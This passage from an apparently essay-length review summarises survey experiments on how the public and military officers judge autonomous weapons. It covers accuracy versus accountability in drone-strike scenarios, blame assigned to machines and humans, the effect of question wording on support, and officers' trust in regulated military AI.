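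The second figure is imprecise. The published numbers imply a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, so the promise might have lowered support slightly or raised it from 13% to as much as 24%. Even the largest increase in that range would be far smaller than the effect of accuracy, and the researchers again found no effect when they repeated the comparison in a larger survey.

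In that survey of 1,037 other Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths from the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. This rules out the explanation that people see no difference in accountability between the two drones. Respondents' beliefs about accountability did not predict which drone they preferred.

People also seem to think about responsibility mainly when someone reminds them of it. When participants in the main experiment explained their choice in their own words, only 8 of the 216 who had read nothing about the size of the risk mentioned responsibility. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites a 2020 poll in which 53% of opponents of autonomous weapons agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable, but agreeing with a statement on a list takes much less concern than raising the subject yourself.

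The experiment is a weaker test of accountability than it appears from the numbers. The information about risk favored one drone, but the promise of accountability applied whichever drone the commander used, so it gave participants little reason to switch. Participants also read only a promise, with no named officer, no inquiry and nobody sent to prison. The result counts against the idea that a sentence about accountable officers makes the public accept autonomous weapons, but it provides little evidence about whether a serious inquiry would restore trust after a strike.

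About a third of participants still chose the remote-controlled drone when it was much more likely than the autonomous one to hit civilians. In a separate survey of 300 people who read nothing about the size of the risk, the average guess was that the autonomous drone had a 55% chance of misidentifying a target, compared with 37% for the remote-controlled drone. Even people who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the human pilot. Some wrote that a human should make any decision to kill, or that humans, unlike computers, have compassion.

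The samples were better educated than the American public, and participants had to choose one of the drones even if they wanted neither. The direction of the main result is still convincing because the effect is so large and the four-country experiment also found that information about risk changes support.

### Whom people blame

In the oldest experiment on this subject, *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), James Walsh found that Americans still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused a bad outcome, and also blamed its designers and programmers. Together with Zwald and colleagues' result, this suggests that the public may shift some of the blame from the operator to people with more power over the weapon. But the two studies used different stories and questions, so comparing them provides only tentative evidence.

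Other experiments suggest, less reassuringly, that people may blame the machine. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. If the public reacts this way to a real strike, the retribution gap may be smaller than philosophers fear, because people would have a target for their anger. But that anger would do nothing for the victims, and it could reduce pressure on the general who sent the machine.

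Russians also seem to treat machines as partly responsible. In *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones*, Zernova and Rodionova (2025) gave 1,103 people in Russia stories about operations involving two states, whereas most such research uses stories about terrorists. Participants rated humans as the most responsible, but they rated AI drones as more responsible than remotely piloted ones. This is strange if responsibility depends on control, because participants assigned some responsibility to the machine itself.

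People who trusted drones more also assigned them more responsibility, as did people who tended to see drones as humanlike. Blame and trust can therefore go together, perhaps because someone who thinks of a drone as a capable agent is readier both to rely on it and to hold it responsible.

In Dutch surveys published in 2019, Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues also measured blame and trust separately. Military and civilian respondents read about either a human-operated or an autonomous drone protecting a supply convoy from a vehicle approaching at high speed. The civilians blamed the autonomous drone more for its actions and were more anxious about what such drones would do in future, but they trusted both kinds equally.

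In *AI in the Sky*, Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people whether an agent should launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. The agent was a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Only 51% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgments about the drone, compared with 72% for the AI. Among respondents who were comfortable judging the agent, more than 80% wanted it to launch, whether it was a human or a machine. But they blamed the human pilot differently from the machines. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command that can justify the pilot's decision, and are less likely to see a machine that way.

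That explanation matters for accountability because people who picture the drone as acting alone may not think to ask who bought, tested and sent it. Researchers can encourage this picture by asking respondents how much the drone is to blame. A fairer question would also list the commander, manufacturer and minister, and let respondents answer that nobody is to blame.

### How wording changes support

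In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested Human Rights Watch's claim that autonomous weapons might violate the "dictates of the public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war for cases that no treaty covers. Carpenter asked Americans how they felt about such weapons and why, and about 55% were opposed.

Michael Horowitz later asked a similar question and found 48% opposed and 38% in favour. Opposition fell when he told some participants that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they would work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

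*How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Carpenter, 2016) objected that these were leading questions. Participants heard possible benefits stated as facts but heard nothing about robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians. Carpenter also argued that conscience is what people think is right, whatever the military advantage. In the 2013 survey, most supporters wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents more often gave moral reasons.

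Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, replied that he had measured how much context changes opinion, not the public conscience. Most people know little about these weapons, so politicians and campaigners will shape what they think. Neutral questions also have problems, because people who oppose all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. He pointed out that some participants had read that autonomous weapons were no better than others, but acknowledged that none had read that they were worse.

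As Carpenter argues, Horowitz's experiment could not show how the public would react to a fair account of both benefits and dangers. Horowitz is also right that people may change their answer to a neutral question after hearing a single argument. The later research on misidentification supports both points, since opinion changed greatly when it tested a moral concern, the safety of civilians.

Recent polls show the same sensitivity. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, almost the same split as Horowitz's. Opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them.

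Survey results for China also differ widely. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 60% of Chinese respondents opposed using the weapons in war. But in the January 2026 survey, China was among the countries most supportive of military AI, and its average rating of the autonomous defence system was above the scale's midpoint. Chinese opinion may have changed, but the surveys also used different samples and questions. The Ipsos question was about weapons that choose and attack targets in war, while the 2026 question was about a defence system.

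Some opposition to autonomous weapons would probably remain however the question was worded. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two American surveys to sort people by whether their view was a moral conviction and whether it concerned the weapons themselves or their results. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons, and some views depended on results, especially whether the weapons protected civilians. Better software could win over some of these people, but not those who think it is wrong for any machine to decide to kill.

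### What officers trust

Public opinion is weak evidence of whether soldiers would rely on these weapons, because members of the public do not have to fight beside them. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. In October 2023 each officer read nine descriptions of the US Army using an AI system in a large war against a powerful enemy. Nine features varied at random, including the system's accuracy, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", and Lushenko converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

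| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of the fewest | −0.31 |
| The highest precision instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| A high contribution to the mission instead of a medium one | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. Full autonomy lowered trust by about as much as international regulation raised it. Average trust was nearly the same under international rules (0.67) as under American ones (0.66). These results are the best evidence so far that outside oversight makes the likely users of military AI trust it more.

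However, officers may trust regulated AI partly because they expect regulation to make them less accountable. Lushenko suggests that approval by political authorities may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong, and regulation may work in the same way. The experiment cannot separate this motive from a belief that regulated systems are safer. Researchers could separate the two by telling some officers that following the rules would protect them from prosecution and telling others that it would not.

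The officers also had other reasons. One wanted precision above 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". That officer seems to treat accuracy as a partial substitute for accountability, much as the participants in the Nigerian scenario did. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it would be a big part of the future.

Officers who favoured congressional approval for AI trusted the technology about 0.14 more, although the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.10). Even if the difference is real, it is between officers with different opinions, so it does not show that a vote in Congress would change anyone's trust.

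Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which is close to Roff and Danks's thin trust. Before giving their rating, the officers learned how many civilians had died, so they may partly have been judging the result, which a commander does not know when deciding whether to use the technology.

Roff and Danks's proposal that soldiers should get to know a weapon has only slight support so far. War on the Rocks reported an earlier survey of controllers who had worked with both manned and unmanned aircraft. Controllers with more experience may have trusted unmanned aircraft more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and human pilots on the ground flew those aircraft.

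*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes a close replica of an AI system that armies use to help choose targets. Researchers could have officers use a replica like that, tell half of them that they would have to explain their decisions to a board afterwards, and count how often each group accepted the software's bad advice.

### Trust after something has gone wrong

No published study seems to have varied what an army did after an autonomous weapon killed civilians, such as holding an inquiry or punishing someone, and then measured trust in the army. The prediction that citizens' trust recovers faster after an explanation and compensation therefore remains untested for these weapons.

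*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) provides fairly close evidence on how oversight affects trust. A survey in March 2021 examined whether Americans' view of a drone strike depended on how the military used the drone, and on whether one country or several set the limits that protected civilians. Both can shape whether people consider a strike legitimate. But the survey covered limits that apply before a strike, not inquiries into deaths afterwards. It also concerned drones in general rather than autonomous weapons, and people can think a strike legitimate without trusting the government that ordered it.

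The best evidence on what happens after civilian deaths comes from non-autonomous weapons. In *Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars* (2019), Jason Lyall studied an American aid programme in Afghanistan that investigated 1,061 incidents between 2011 and 2013. Roughly half led to help for the victims, and whether help arrived was close to random. Taliban attacks on Afghan and international forces fell after incidents where victims received help.

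People may have been more willing to cooperate with those forces because the aid changed their opinion of them, or simply because they needed the help. The aid also didn't make anyone accountable for the deaths, because nobody had to explain them or face a penalty. Still, the study measured what happened in a real war, which surveys about hypothetical drones cannot do.

There is another reason not to conclude from the Nigerian scenario that accuracy matters and accountability doesn't. Participants were given each drone's error rate by the researchers and had no particular reason to doubt it. A government would have to persuade people that its figures were true, which is harder after an episode like the Kabul strike.

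Accountability might therefore matter mainly because it makes claims about accuracy believable. An experiment could test this by telling all participants the same low error rate for an autonomous drone. Half would read that the manufacturer had supplied the figure, and half that an independent inspector had confirmed it and could go to prison for falsifying it. This would be a much fairer test of accountability than one sentence about unnamed officers, and accountability would fail it if the second group were no more willing to accept the drone.
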